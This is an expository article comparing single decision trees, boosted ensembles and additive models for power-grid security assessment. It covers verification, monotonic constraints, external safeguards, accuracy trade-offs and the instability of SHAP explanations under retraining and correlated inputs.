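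For ensembles of 100 trees of depth 5, including XGBoost, two solver methods each proved their answers optimal in more than 99% of cases within 15 minutes. On random forests, the faster method's median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across datasets. Quicker approximate methods exist, but Khouna and colleagues cite cases where these methods recommended changes more than ten times larger than necessary.

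The smallest change may also be unrealistic. Without a restriction, the share of answers that resembled real data ranged from 18% to 96% across the ten datasets. Khouna and colleagues added a test for unusual states to the solver's conditions, which raised the share to 100% and the median times to between 9 and 43 seconds. A grid needs a stricter condition, because a solver might otherwise propose lowering the flow on one line while every other flow stays the same, which is physically impossible. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) points out that such problems often have to include the network's equations, which standard verification tools do not accept directly.

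A sufficient reason also guarantees less than an operator might assume, because it preserves the predicted class but not the model's confidence (*Beyond Explaining Predictions*, 2026). In model B, a heavily loaded line guarantees the alarm, but the estimated probability of insecurity still depends on the reserves. The paper proposes a version that covers the confidence too.

### Why many trees are harder to explain than one

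*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares how hard it is to compute five kinds of explanation for a single decision tree and for an ensemble. In this table, "fast" means the computing time grows only polynomially with the model's size.

| Task | One tree | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a given set of inputs is a sufficient reason | Fast | coNP-complete |
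| Find the fewest inputs whose change alters the prediction | Fast | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Count how often the prediction stays the same when other inputs vary | Fast | #P-complete |
| Compute an input's SHAP value | Fast | #P-hard |

For the tasks not marked "fast", no known algorithm is fast in every case, and most researchers believe none exists. The #P tasks involve counting solutions, which they believe is harder than finding one. The $\Sigma_2^P$ task would probably remain hard even if a computer could solve every NP problem instantly.

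The difficulty comes from the number of leaf combinations, which can reach $m^k$ in an ensemble of $k$ trees with $m$ leaves each. Three trees with 100 leaves each have up to a million combinations, which a computer can check one by one, but 400 trees with four leaves each have up to about $10^{240}$. Making the trees smaller therefore does not help in general, because the number of trees is in the exponent. If the number of trees is small and fixed, four of the five tasks can be solved in polynomial time, but finding the smallest sufficient reason stays hard even for one tree.

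Ensembles whose trees have only one test each are an exception. As the previous section showed, such an ensemble is a sum of one-input curves, so a program can check a sufficient reason for an alarm by setting each free input to the lowest point of its curve and testing whether the alarm still sounds. With two tests per tree, the inputs interact and this shortcut fails.

Bassan and colleagues advise practitioners to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones, contrary to the usual practice in boosting. That would make explanations easier to compute but not necessarily easier to understand, since nobody can take in three trees with thousands of leaves at a glance.

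These are worst-case results. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that an NP-hard problem can still be solvable in practice. They report that better algorithms and hardware have made leading solvers for one common class of such problems between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. The median time of half a second to compute a remedy with its conditions supports their point. But the mean was four times the median because some cases took much longer, and an operator with a deadline has to plan for those cases.

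The last row of the table is consistent with TreeSHAP, which computes SHAP values for large ensembles in a fraction of a second, because the two results concern different outputs. TreeSHAP explains the summed score, so it can treat each tree separately and add up the results. Bassan and colleagues define SHAP on the class that the ensemble predicts, such as 1 for an alarm and 0 for no alarm. The class depends on whether the whole sum passes a threshold, so no tree's share can be worked out alone.

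The harder calculation, on the class, distinguishes models A and B, whose SHAP values on the summed score are identical. As before, H and R are each true half the time, independently. Model A's alarm sounds only if both are true, so the expected class is 0.25 when neither input is known, 0.5 when one is known to be true and 1 when both are. This gives each input a SHAP value of 0.375. In model B, H alone decides the alarm, so H gets 0.5 and R gets 0.

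### Proving a rule about the whole model

An engineer may want to know that more line loading never lowers the risk score. Model A's score is

$$-3 + 2[H] + 5[H \text{ and } R].$$

It can be built from two trees. The first tests H and has two leaves. The second tests H and then R, and has three. That makes six combinations of leaves, but three are impossible because they need H to be true in one tree and false in the other. The possible ones are:

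- H false: a score of −3, whatever the reserves.
- H true and R false: −1.
- H true and R true: 4.

When H changes from false to true, the score rises from −3 to −1 if reserves are sufficient and from −3 to 4 if they are low. The rule therefore holds for every state, and no sampling was necessary.

Running the same check on hundreds of trees would lead to the explosion of combinations described above. The size of the explosion depends partly on how many inputs the trees share. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) presents a method that skips impossible combinations, but the method worked less well for recognising digits from 784 inputs, because the trees had few inputs in common and the number of paths exploded. A grid model that takes 272 measurements as inputs could have the same problem.

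Kumar wrote each tree as nested if-then-else statements, summed their outputs, and had a solver look for a violation of a given rule. If the solver finds one, engineers have a concrete state to examine. If it proves that there is none, the rule holds over the whole range of inputs. Kumar checked four rules on his earthquake model, which had 100 trees of depth 5 with 2,380 leaves, and the solver found a violation of each within a second. In one violation, stronger shaking lowered the predicted risk.

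*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes an earlier solver method that often needed more than ten minutes for 100 trees of depth up to 10. Kumar's model was shallower and had only four inputs, so his times are weak evidence of how long a grid model would take. A model that people can read is not always easy for a solver to check. One rule took 22 minutes on an EBM, the additive model from the previous section.

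When an exact answer takes too long to compute, a bound may be enough. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced Veritas, a program that can return limits on the highest or lowest possible score. If the upper limit for some region of inputs is below the alarm threshold, engineers have proved that the model never raises an alarm there, even without knowing the exact maximum.

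Kumar also compared verification with SHAP. One of his rules was that the model should not predict sliding where groundwater is more than 5 m deep. At a point where the depth was 5.65 m, the model predicted a 91% probability of sliding, and SHAP ranked groundwater last of the four inputs. Kumar concludes that such explanations cannot replace verification. The SHAP values were accurate, since the model's fault was that it gave groundwater too little influence. But to find the fault from them, an engineer would have had to know the rule already and look at the bottom of the ranking.

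Proofs of this kind don't show that a model is accurate. A model that never predicts sliding satisfies all four of Kumar's rules but is right at only 58% of the sites, so engineers also need ordinary accuracy tests. They also need to check that each rule holds for the grid, for example by raising a line's load in the simulator.

### Building a rule into training

During training, engineers can also impose a monotonic constraint, which forces the ensemble's score to move in only one direction as an input rises. According to *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), three widely used boosting programs, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, enforce the constraint by restricting which tests a tree may use. If the score must not fall as line loading rises, for example, the program rejects any test that would give the more heavily loaded side a lower output, and it prevents later tests from reversing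 that order.

If no tree's output falls as the load rises, their sum doesn't fall either, so the rule can easily be verified one tree at a time. Kumar constrained three inputs, including shaking, and had the solver check the rule on shaking for each of the 100 trees separately, which took 0.6 seconds in total. Checking the whole ensemble at once took 480 seconds. Some ensembles that obey the rule will still fail the tree-by-tree check, because one tree's output may fall while another's rises by more.

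In Kumar's case, the constraints reduced accuracy from 82.5% to 69.3%, which removed more than half of the model's advantage over never predicting sliding. Constraining shaking alone in an EBM reduced accuracy from 80.1% to 70.5%. Such a large loss suggests that the unconstrained models had used the strength of shaking as a stand-in for something missing from the data, perhaps the type of soil. None of his 33 model variants was both more than 80% accurate and fully consistent with the rules. The loss of accuracy could be much smaller on a grid, where simulated labels follow the physics and engineers can add missing inputs.

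Constraints on single inputs also cannot express every rule. The constrained XGBoost model still predicted sliding far from any free face under weak shaking, because a score that can only rise with shaking may already be too high when shaking is weak. An EBM with constraints on all four inputs satisfied three of the four rules. It broke the groundwater rule only narrowly, with a predicted probability of 50.3%, but its accuracy was 67.2%. Kumar recommends repeating a cycle of training the model, looking for violations, correcting them and verifying again.

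### Safeguards outside the model

The remaining safeguards do not require anyone to understand the model. The simplest is to simulate every state that it flags, so that the operator sees only confirmed dangers. Suppose that, for one snapshot of the grid, the model flags 5% of the 1,980 contingencies in the French study. Simulating those 99 on a hundred cores would take less than a minute, compared with about 14 minutes for all 1,980.

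This removes false alarms but doesn't catch missed dangers, because nobody simulates the states the model passes. In the screening by Sabot and colleagues, about one in 900 passed scenarios was insecure, so a random check of 1,000 would on average find only about one. Engineers would find more by simulating states whose scores fall just below the alarm threshold. They would still need some random checks, since the model can also give an insecure state a score far below the threshold.

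An action filter checks a proposed remedy before anyone carries it out. For example, software can calculate how switching a line would change power flows, and block the action if it would overload equipment or leave the grid unable to survive the loss of another element. The filter works the same way whether the proposal comes from a tree, an ensemble or an operator. It cannot help when nobody proposes an action because the model raised no alarm, and it protects only against the dangers its designers included.

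A conservative fallback takes over when the model is outside the conditions in which engineers tested it. The static limits that most operators already use are the natural choice. Software can switch to them when a measurement is missing, an input leaves the range covered by a proof, or a line that was always in service in the training data is out of service. Checking each input separately is not enough, because every reading can be normal while the combination is new. The test for unusual states that Khouna and colleagues used could also be used here.

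The threshold for switching to the fallback needs to be set as carefully as the alarm threshold. If it is too strict, the grid will run on static limits for much of the year, and prolonged caution is expensive, as Spain has found. If it is too loose, the operator will rely on the model in states where nobody has evidence that it works.

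## How much accuracy a single tree gives up

Rudin's claim that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones concerns overall accuracy. Operators care more about missed dangers and false alarms. When dangerous states are rare, two models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in both.

### Half a percentage point

Take 10,000 grid states, 100 of them dangerous for a given contingency. Suppose that a single tree has a recall of 95% and raises a false alarm for 1% of the safe states, while a boosted ensemble has a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. With these invented figures, the models compare as follows:

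| | Single tree | Boosted ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous states missed | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 99 | about 50 |
| Precision | 49% | 67% |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.5% |

The single tree misses five times as many dangerous states as the boosted ensemble and raises twice as many false alarms, although its accuracy is only about half a percentage point lower. Readers of a benchmark could mistake a gap that small for a tie.

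An operator who checks the grid every 15 minutes sees 10,000 states in about 104 days, so the tree raises roughly one false alarm a day for this contingency. If the operator used a similar tree for each of a hundred contingencies, there would be about one false alarm per check. Ensembles would reduce that to about one every two checks.

In the first section's example, a missed danger cost a thousand times as much as a false alarm. The operator incurs that cost only if the contingency happens, so at a 1% chance, a miss costs as much as ten false alarms on average. The tree's errors then cost as much as 149 false alarms and the ensemble's about 60, and slightly more than half of the difference comes from false alarms. If a storm raises the chance to 10%, the totals rise to 599 and 150, and most of the difference comes from the tree's four extra misses.

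An engineer can lower the tree's alarm threshold to catch more dangers, but this also causes more false alarms. Suppose the tree needs a false-alarm rate of 4% to reach a recall of 99%. It then raises 396 false alarms, and its errors cost 406 in normal weather, far more than before. In the storm they cost 496, down from 599 but still more than three times the ensemble's cost. A small tree also offers few thresholds, because every state in a leaf gets the same probability.

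If software simulates each flagged state before alerting the operator, a false alarm wastes little besides computing time, and the main difference is five missed dangers versus one. But some control rooms have little computing time to spare. *Steady-state data-driven dynamic stability assessment in the Korean power system* (Song, Min and Jung, 2025) describes software that assesses South Korea's grid up to six hours ahead. It has to finish the calculations for eight cases within 15 minutes. That is too little time to simulate every contingency, so engineers prepare rule-based responses in advance.

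### Benchmarks on public data

A fair test of single trees should include the best ones available. Fast search programs have made near-optimal trees practical, but it is unclear how much more accurate they are than greedy trees on new data. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024), which compares the two kinds on 109 public datasets, also reviews conflicting results from other studies. Several found the average gain of one to two percentage points mentioned earlier, but others found optimal trees less accurate than greedy ones.

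The greedy method from 1984 that Rudin considers a poor yardstick did rather well in *Experiments with Optimal Model Trees* (2025). Among the trees that test one input at a time, it was the most accurate on seven of 25 classification datasets. A greedy method that puts a small linear model in each leaf was the most accurate on ten. The optimal version of this method was the most accurate on only three, though its trees were much smaller than all the others. Billa and colleagues compared seven methods, including both greedy and optimal sparse trees, and found no consistent winner for yes/no labels. The methods that enforce sparsity took much longer to train.

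Single trees are less accurate than boosted ensembles. In the household survey that Liu and colleagues used, a small tree explained about half as much of the variation in income as 500 boosted trees. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that simple models cannot compete on larger datasets with many inputs, the kind of data that a grid with hundreds of measurements produces.

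A single tree can match an ensemble's accuracy if each test may combine several inputs. Mao and Cao (2024), in *Can a Single Tree Outperform an Entire Forest?*, optimised all the tests of such a tree together and beat random forests by an average of 2.03% on 16 datasets with numerical outcomes. But an operator would have to read tests such as "0.6 × line flow − 0.3 × reserves + 0.2 × voltage is above 0.5". With 272 measurements, a single test could have 272 terms. The tree would still be small, but few people could check it against their experience.

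Additive models, which sum a curve for each input and a few pairwise terms, give up much less accuracy than a single tree. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) ranks six models on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model, had the best average rank at 2.75, ahead of two unrestricted boosting programs, LightGBM at 2.80 and XGBoost at 3.20. On the 24 real datasets, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one was 0.909 for LightGBM and 0.908 for both the EBM and XGBoost. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM with only four interaction terms ranked above XGBoost at predicting numerical values.

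Boosting can also work with fewer trees. *Boosting Revisited* (2025) evaluates methods that readjust the weights of all the trees whenever they add one. When each tree had a single test, these methods equalled or beat standard boosting on 19 of 20 datasets, with much smaller ensembles. With deeper trees, XGBoost and LightGBM tended to be more accurate.

On this evidence, Rudin's claim holds up better for additive models than for single trees. It is unclear how far the claim applies to grids, because Billa et al. and Erickson et al. both excluded the kind of data that a grid simulator produces.

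### Predicting which line failures break up a grid

In *Predicting Dynamic Stability from Static Features in Power Grid Models*, Titz, Kaiser and colleagues (2022) compared a single tree with boosted trees on simulated grids. They removed one transmission line at a time and simulated the grid's response to see whether it settled or permanently lost synchrony, which can split a grid into separate parts. The models had to predict the outcome from the grid's state before the failure.

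The eight datasets each contained between 21,936 and 126,508 simulated line failures. Three used the layout of the British transmission grid, with 120 nodes, and five used artificial 50-node layouts resembling the US grid. Real grids rarely lose synchrony, so Titz and colleagues loaded their simulated grids heavily and did not require them to survive every failure of a single line.

Some of the 27 inputs described only the layout, such as the number of separate routes between the two ends of the failed line. These were poor predictors. The best ones measured whether the rest of the grid could take over the failed line's power. One was the ratio

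$$r = \frac{\text{power on the failed line}}{\text{spare capacity of all other routes between its ends}}.$$

Another, $l$, was the highest load on any remaining line, as estimated by a simplified calculation. Titz and colleagues combined the two into a one-variable rule, which predicts danger when

$$c = \sqrt{r^2 + l^2}$$

exceeds a threshold. If a line carries 60 units of power and the other routes can take 80 more, $r$ is 0.75. If the most heavily loaded remaining line would then run exactly at its limit, $l$ is 1 and $c$ is 1.25.

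They compared this rule with a single decision tree, boosted stumps (trees with one test each) and full boosted trees, and scored each by average precision. To compute the score, rank the line failures from most to least risky. At each truly dangerous failure, calculate the precision, which is the share of failures up to that place that are dangerous, then average these values. If the dangerous failures are in places 1, 2 and 4, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.92. This measure suits a control room that can simulate only the top of the list, because it is higher when the dangerous failures are ranked near the top.

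All three models beat the one-variable rule on familiar grids, and the more complex models did better. The full boosted trees performed best on all eight datasets, with an average precision above 0.996 across them. Most of their errors were on line failures that were hard to classify from the two most important inputs, though the ensemble got many such cases right by using other inputs. The single tree performed best with fewer inputs than the ensemble, probably because each path can include only a few tests.

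Engineers have to train these models mostly on simulated grids, so Titz and colleagues also tested each model on a different dataset from the one used to train it, for example by training on US-style layouts and testing on the British one. The full boosted trees and the stumps lost some precision but still beat the one-variable rule, which the single tree failed to do.

This is serious evidence against the single tree, since an operator's grid will always differ somewhat from the simulated one. But part of the tree's deficit may come from how average precision works. A tree gives all the cases in a leaf the same score, so it cannot rank them, whereas the one-variable rule gives almost every case its own score. Titz and colleagues also paired the datasets arbitrarily, and engineers who trained a tree on grids resembling their own might get better results.

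The result also leaves room for a model that is both readable and accurate. The stumps that handled unfamiliar grids are also readable because they add up to one curve per input. The one-variable rule is even simpler, and it performed at least as well as the tree on those grids because its single input already contained much of the relevant physics.

Large neural networks can also fail on an unfamiliar grid, and looking only at recall, the share of unstable events caught, can hide the failure. *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) describes a network that had 97.5% recall and 92.9% accuracy on a grid it had trained on. On a grid for which it had no training labels, its recall rose to 100%, but its accuracy fell to 67.8% because it predicted instability almost everywhere.

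### How much simulation each model needs

A tree's accuracy also depends on how many states engineers have simulated. Arowolo and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 22 contingencies on 12, 120, 1,200 or 12,000 states. They compared TabPFN, the pretrained network from the first section, with six other models, including a single tree and XGBoost. Their main score was the average of the F1 scores for secure and insecure states.

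With 120 states per contingency, TabPFN scored about 90%, and XGBoost, the next best model, scored about five points lower. The single tree and the remaining models needed roughly ten times as many states to reach a similar score.

TabPFN was also the only model that detected more than 80% of the insecure states at that size, so the tree and XGBoost each missed at least a fifth. With 12,000 states, the gaps were much smaller. TabPFN detected 96.4% of insecure states, and only two models did better, neither based on trees.

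On this test grid, one simulation takes about 0.2 seconds, so going from 120 to 1,200 states adds less than four minutes of processor time per contingency. Simulating a large grid takes longer. In the French study, each simulation took 42 core-seconds. At that rate, 1,200 states would take 14 core-hours per contingency, and all 1,980 contingencies on the French list would take just under three hours on that study's 10,000 cores.

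Engineers who can simulate in advance can therefore make up much of a tree's disadvantage with more data. This is harder after an unplanned change in the grid's layout, when the old models may no longer be valid and the operator needs new ones quickly. XGBoost would then be useful because it needs less data, and TabPFN would be even more useful for the same reason.

Speed is no reason to prefer the tree over XGBoost. In tests by Arowolo and colleagues, each took just over two seconds to train on 12,000 states, not counting the time spent choosing settings. Each then assessed 12,000 new states in a small fraction of a second. TabPFN took about 28 seconds for the same assessment, on a powerful graphics processor.

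### A grid controller in 100 leaves

A single tree did as well as a far larger model in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, by Dmitruka and Freivalds. They first trained a neural network by trial and error to relieve overloaded lines on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, choosing among 219 switching actions. They then recorded the network's choices in states where at least one line was above 85% of its limit, and trained a single tree and a random forest to imitate those choices. The single tree had 100 leaves and 199 nodes, while the forest had 100 trees and 190,628 nodes.

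Each model then ran the grid in 100 new test episodes of up to three weeks:

| Controller | Episodes completed |
|---|---|
| No action | 3 |
| Neural network | 37 |
| Single tree | 59 |
| Random forest | 59 |

The tree kept the grid running for a total of 472,802 five-minute steps, and the forest for 472,804. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, compared with 63.3% for the forest. Dmitruka and Freivalds conclude that the forest is not worth its complexity here.

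The tree beat the neural network under conditions that favoured the tree. The network was not fully trained and still chose partly at random among actions, while the tree always chose its top-rated action. The task was also easy to compress. A single leaf covered 89.6% of the cases and always recommended the same switching action, so the tree mainly had to identify the exceptions.

The number of completed episodes also doesn't show how close the grid came to trouble. In one completed episode, the tree briefly overloaded a line to more than 1.2 times its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, but an operator might not. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend independent safety checks for any real use of the tree.

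The comparison uses a random forest rather than a boosted ensemble, and a grid with 14 substations is very small. The tree is 18 levels deep, so an operator may have to follow as many as 18 tests for one prediction, although an engineer could review all 100 leaves beforehand.

The tree mainly tests which equipment is connected where, whereas the neural network relied mostly on line loads. Dmitruka and Freivalds find the tree's terms closer to how operators think about switching. They also warn that its rules may fail when the same layout occurs with different power flows. This worry is reasonable, since single trees performed poorly on unfamiliar grids in the study by Titz and colleagues.

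### Water, rail and connected devices

On some other infrastructure data, a single tree appears to match boosting. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, trained models to detect attacks on a Singapore water treatment testbed with 51 sensors and actuators. A single tree and gradient boosting both reached a best accuracy of 95%.

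However, the test data had 449,919 records, one per second, and only 53,900 of them came from attacks. A model that called every record normal would have been 88% accurate. An accuracy of 95% means about 22,500 errors, so either model could have missed as many as 42% of the attack records, and one could have missed more than the other despite their equal accuracy.

Ensembles did better than single trees in two studies, one of metro equipment faults and one of power cuts. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (2025) uses sensor data from a Portuguese metro operator to identify faults. It tested single trees that update as data arrive, and their performance fell noticeably with simple inputs such as averages because they handled the rarer faults badly. A forest of such trees reached 97.5% accuracy, though it too had trouble with one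 kind of air leak. In *Machine Learning Model Development to Predict Power Outage Duration (POD)*, XGBoost predicted how long power cuts in a Turkish city would last with 98.4% accuracy, better than a single tree.

The closest result comes from *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), which covers attacks on internet-connected devices. The single tree had an F1 score of 0.9854 and XGBoost 0.9856, and both caught 97.2% of attacks. But attacks made up well over half of that test set, so false alarms had little effect on the score. On a second test set, with equal numbers of attacks and normal cases, the tree raised false alarms for 0.97% of normal cases and a random forest for 0.23%. The forest's recall was only slightly lower. If 1% of cases on a real network were attacks, about half of the tree's alarms would be false, compared with about a fifth of the forest's.

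## Whether explanations survive retraining and correlated inputs

Engineers have to retrain a security model when the grid changes enough to make the old one unreliable, for example after a new line enters service. The new model may be as accurate as the old one, yet its explanations for the same alarms may differ. Correlated inputs make this more likely. Two voltage sensors at neighbouring substations record almost the same signal, so a training algorithm can use either one with hardly any effect on the model's errors.

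Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, cite a warning that experts may come to mistrust a model if each new version needs a different interpretation. They distinguish predictive stability, or how little a model's outputs change after retraining, from structural stability, or how little the model itself changes. Two models can give identical outputs for different reasons, so structural stability is harder to achieve.

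### Three new states

The toy tree from the first section was grown from 20 grid states. It tested first whether a line was heavily loaded (H) and then whether reserves were low (R). Suppose engineers now simulate three more states, all with a heavily loaded line and adequate reserves, and all secure. The weighted impurities become:

| | 20 states | 23 states |
|---|---|---|
| Testing H first | 0.133 | 0.193 |
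| Testing R first | 0.200 | 0.174 |

The algorithm now puts R at the root, and every path starts with a different test:

| Old tree | New tree |
|---|---|
| H no: secure | R no: secure |
| H yes, R no: secure | R yes, H no: secure |
| H yes, R yes: insecure | R yes, H yes: insecure |

The old and new trees make the same prediction for every state, but their explanations on a quiet day differ, though both are true. The operator used to read that the grid was secure because the line was not heavily loaded, and now reads that it is secure because reserves are adequate. In a larger tree, a new root also changes the branches below it, because each one receives a different group of states. The algorithm then picks new tests and cut-offs in those branches, and some predictions change.

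In 1996, Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped develop both the standard tree-growing method and random forests, explained why retraining can change a tree. When many different models predict about equally well, a slight change in the data can change which one is best, as Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) recount in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*. Breiman gave trees an "A+" for interpretability and a B for prediction, and he developed random forests mainly to improve stability.

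In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026), a decision tree had a mean instability of only 0.002 when one training record was removed, but 0.317 when the whole training set was redrawn at random. Retraining after a change in the grid's layout is closer to redrawing the whole set. Averaging many trees grown on random parts of the data reduced the 0.317 to 0.125, but left no single tree to read.

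### Steadier trees and what they cost

Bertsimas and Digalakis look for a stable tree that is still a single tree. They first define how far apart two paths $p$ and $q$ are. For numerical inputs,

$$d(p,q) = \sum_j \frac{|u_j^p - u_j^q| + |l_j^p - l_j^q|}{2(u_j - l_j)} + \kappa\,[\text{the predictions differ}],$$

where $u_j^p$ and $l_j^p$ are the upper and lower limits that path $p$ sets on input $j$, $u_j - l_j$ is the input's full range, and $\kappa$ is a fixed penalty. If one path requires a line load above 90% and the other a load above 80%, on a scale from 0 to 100%, that input adds 0.05. To compare two trees, they match the paths of one with the paths of the other as closely as possible. The order of the tests on a path makes no difference, so the two toy trees have identical alarm paths and differ only in their secure ones.

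Bertsimas and Digalakis use a measure of the distance between trees to identify the most stable ones in a trained collection. On six medical problems, they gained 38% in stability on average and lost 4.6% in predictive power. That loss may be acceptable for a tree that a doctor consults for years. On a grid, it depends on which predictions get worse, because the average loss can include a few more missed dangers.

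*Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026), which grew trees to choose settings for software, found that Gini impurity was more stable than entropy, the other common measure, and performed equally well. Deeper trees found better settings but were less stable. Combining four recommended choices reduced the variation in results by 22% on average across 127 datasets. *Stable Update of Regression Trees* (2024) instead penalises changes during retraining, adjusting the penalty for each data point to the old model's uncertainty there.

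More data also helps keep a tree stable across retraining. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) separates the variation inside a tree's leaves from the variation in its structure, and proves that the structural variation vanishes if the structure stabilizes as the sample grows. Grid engineers can benefit from this more easily than doctors because they can simulate more states. But when a new power line changes which states are dangerous, the tree should change too, and more data cannot prevent that.

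### Why no ranking can meet all three demands

SHAP users often rank inputs by their mean absolute SHAP value over many predictions. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that such a ranking cannot have all three of these properties when inputs are collinear, meaning strongly correlated:

- Faithful: if input $j$ is more important than input $k$ in a model, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$.
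- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, without ties.

Write $\varphi_j(f)$ for the importance of input $j$ in model $f$. The proof assumes that the Rashomon set, the models that predict about equally well, contains two models $f$ and $f'$ that disagree about a pair of inputs:

$$\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f) \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f').$$

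A complete ranking has to put one of the two inputs first, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ first for $f'$. But a ranking faithful to $f'$ has to put $k$ first, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking puts $k$ first.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption, which is easy to satisfy. If two sensors are interchangeable in the data, engineers could swap them inside any model and get a second model that is just as accurate, with the two importances exchanged. Any fixed ranking of the two would then be wrong for half of the models.

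Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The core result needs only the assumption about $f$ and $f'$. The whole project has 305 checked theorems and lemmas, some of which rest on up to 16 further axioms, such as how often boosting uses each input. The checking also exposed two contradictions in their original axioms. Lean cannot establish whether the assumption holds for a particular grid, so engineers have to find that out by retraining.

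Correlation alone does not make a ranking flip. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference in importance between two inputs and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference across retrained models. The chance that a retrained model reverses the usual order is then roughly

$$\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 50% when the inputs are equally important, 16% when $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, and 2% when it is twice as large. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, did so in 2%. On real loan data from Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs and no unstable ones.

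### How boosting favours the first sensor it picks

Suppose sensors A and B have a correlation of $\rho$ and are equally useful. The first tree has to test one of them, and a tiny difference in the data decides that it is A. Once A is in the model, B can add only the part of its signal that A lacks, which is a share $1-\rho^2$ of its variance. Later trees work on the errors that remain, and those errors still slightly favour A. If they use the two sensors in proportion to these signals, A ends up more important than B by a factor of

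$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9 this is about 5.3. The real imbalance is much smaller. When Caraker and colleagues trained XGBoost on simulated data and counted how often the trees tested each input, they found these ratios:

| Depth of trees | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
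| 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Idealised formula | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |

The formula assumes that a tree captures all of A's signal at once, but a single yes/no test captures at most $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed input. The corrected ratio is therefore $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the share captured. The best fit for trees of depth 1 is $\alpha = 0.60$, which gives a ratio of 1.95 at a correlation of 0.9. The correction fails at depth 10, where the ratio is above 2 even for weakly correlated inputs. Trees of depth 3 had the smallest imbalance, which is a modest argument for keeping the trees in an ensemble shallow.

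A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), reports that enlarging the ensemble makes its explanations even less stable. It measures stability as the average correlation between the rankings from repeated runs, so 1 means identical rankings. With simulated inputs correlated at 0.9, a single tuned model scored 0.958 and a much larger model of about 15,000 trees scored 0.938. Averaging the SHAP values of separately trained models gave 0.977. Separate training helps because each model makes its own arbitrary first choice, and these choices cancel out in the average.

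Those three scores are close, but the gap can be much wider on real data. On the breast cancer data, the usual single model scored 0.376 and the average scored 0.925.

### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for the rest.

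A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair, including a pair of inputs near the bottom of the ranking, and a dataset with hundreds of inputs has thousands of pairs. The figure therefore does not mean that two thirds of SHAP rankings are useless. However, 20 models are too few to detect many borderline cases, so Caraker and colleagues consider the figure an underestimate.

Two of their smaller experiments are more relevant to infrastructure. The first used simulated data with 20 pairs of inputs, each pair correlated at 0.8. Seven pairs were unstable when the two classes were equally common, but all 20 were unstable when one class was five times as common as the other. Insecure grid states are usually much rarer than the less common class in that test. In the second experiment, they derived inputs from simulated time series, as engineers often do with sensor data. A raw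 signal and its own five-step average had a correlation of 0.996 and changed places in about half of the comparisons.

Fixing the random seed only partly solves the problem, because the purpose of retraining is to learn from new rows. Without random sampling of rows or inputs, XGBoost produces the same model every time from the same data. But when only the training rows varied, 45 of the 435 pairs in the breast cancer data were still unstable.

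All these figures concern overall rankings, but an operator sees the explanation of one alarm. Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single predictions are usually at least as unstable, because an overall ranking averages out some of the variation. They compared 25 models in a simulation of loan decisions with five correlated kinds of income. The main reason for rejection varied between models for 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants. An operator could see the same alarm attributed to line load one month and to a neighbouring line's load the next.

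### Averaging and reporting ties

Since no ranking can have all three properties, Caraker and colleagues give up completeness. They train about 25 models with different seeds, average each input's importance over the models, and calculate for each pair

$$Z = \frac{|\text{mean difference in importance}|}{s/\sqrt{25}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference across the models. If $Z$ is below 1.96, they report a tie. The operator would then read that two sensors matter about equally, instead of an order that the next retraining might reverse.

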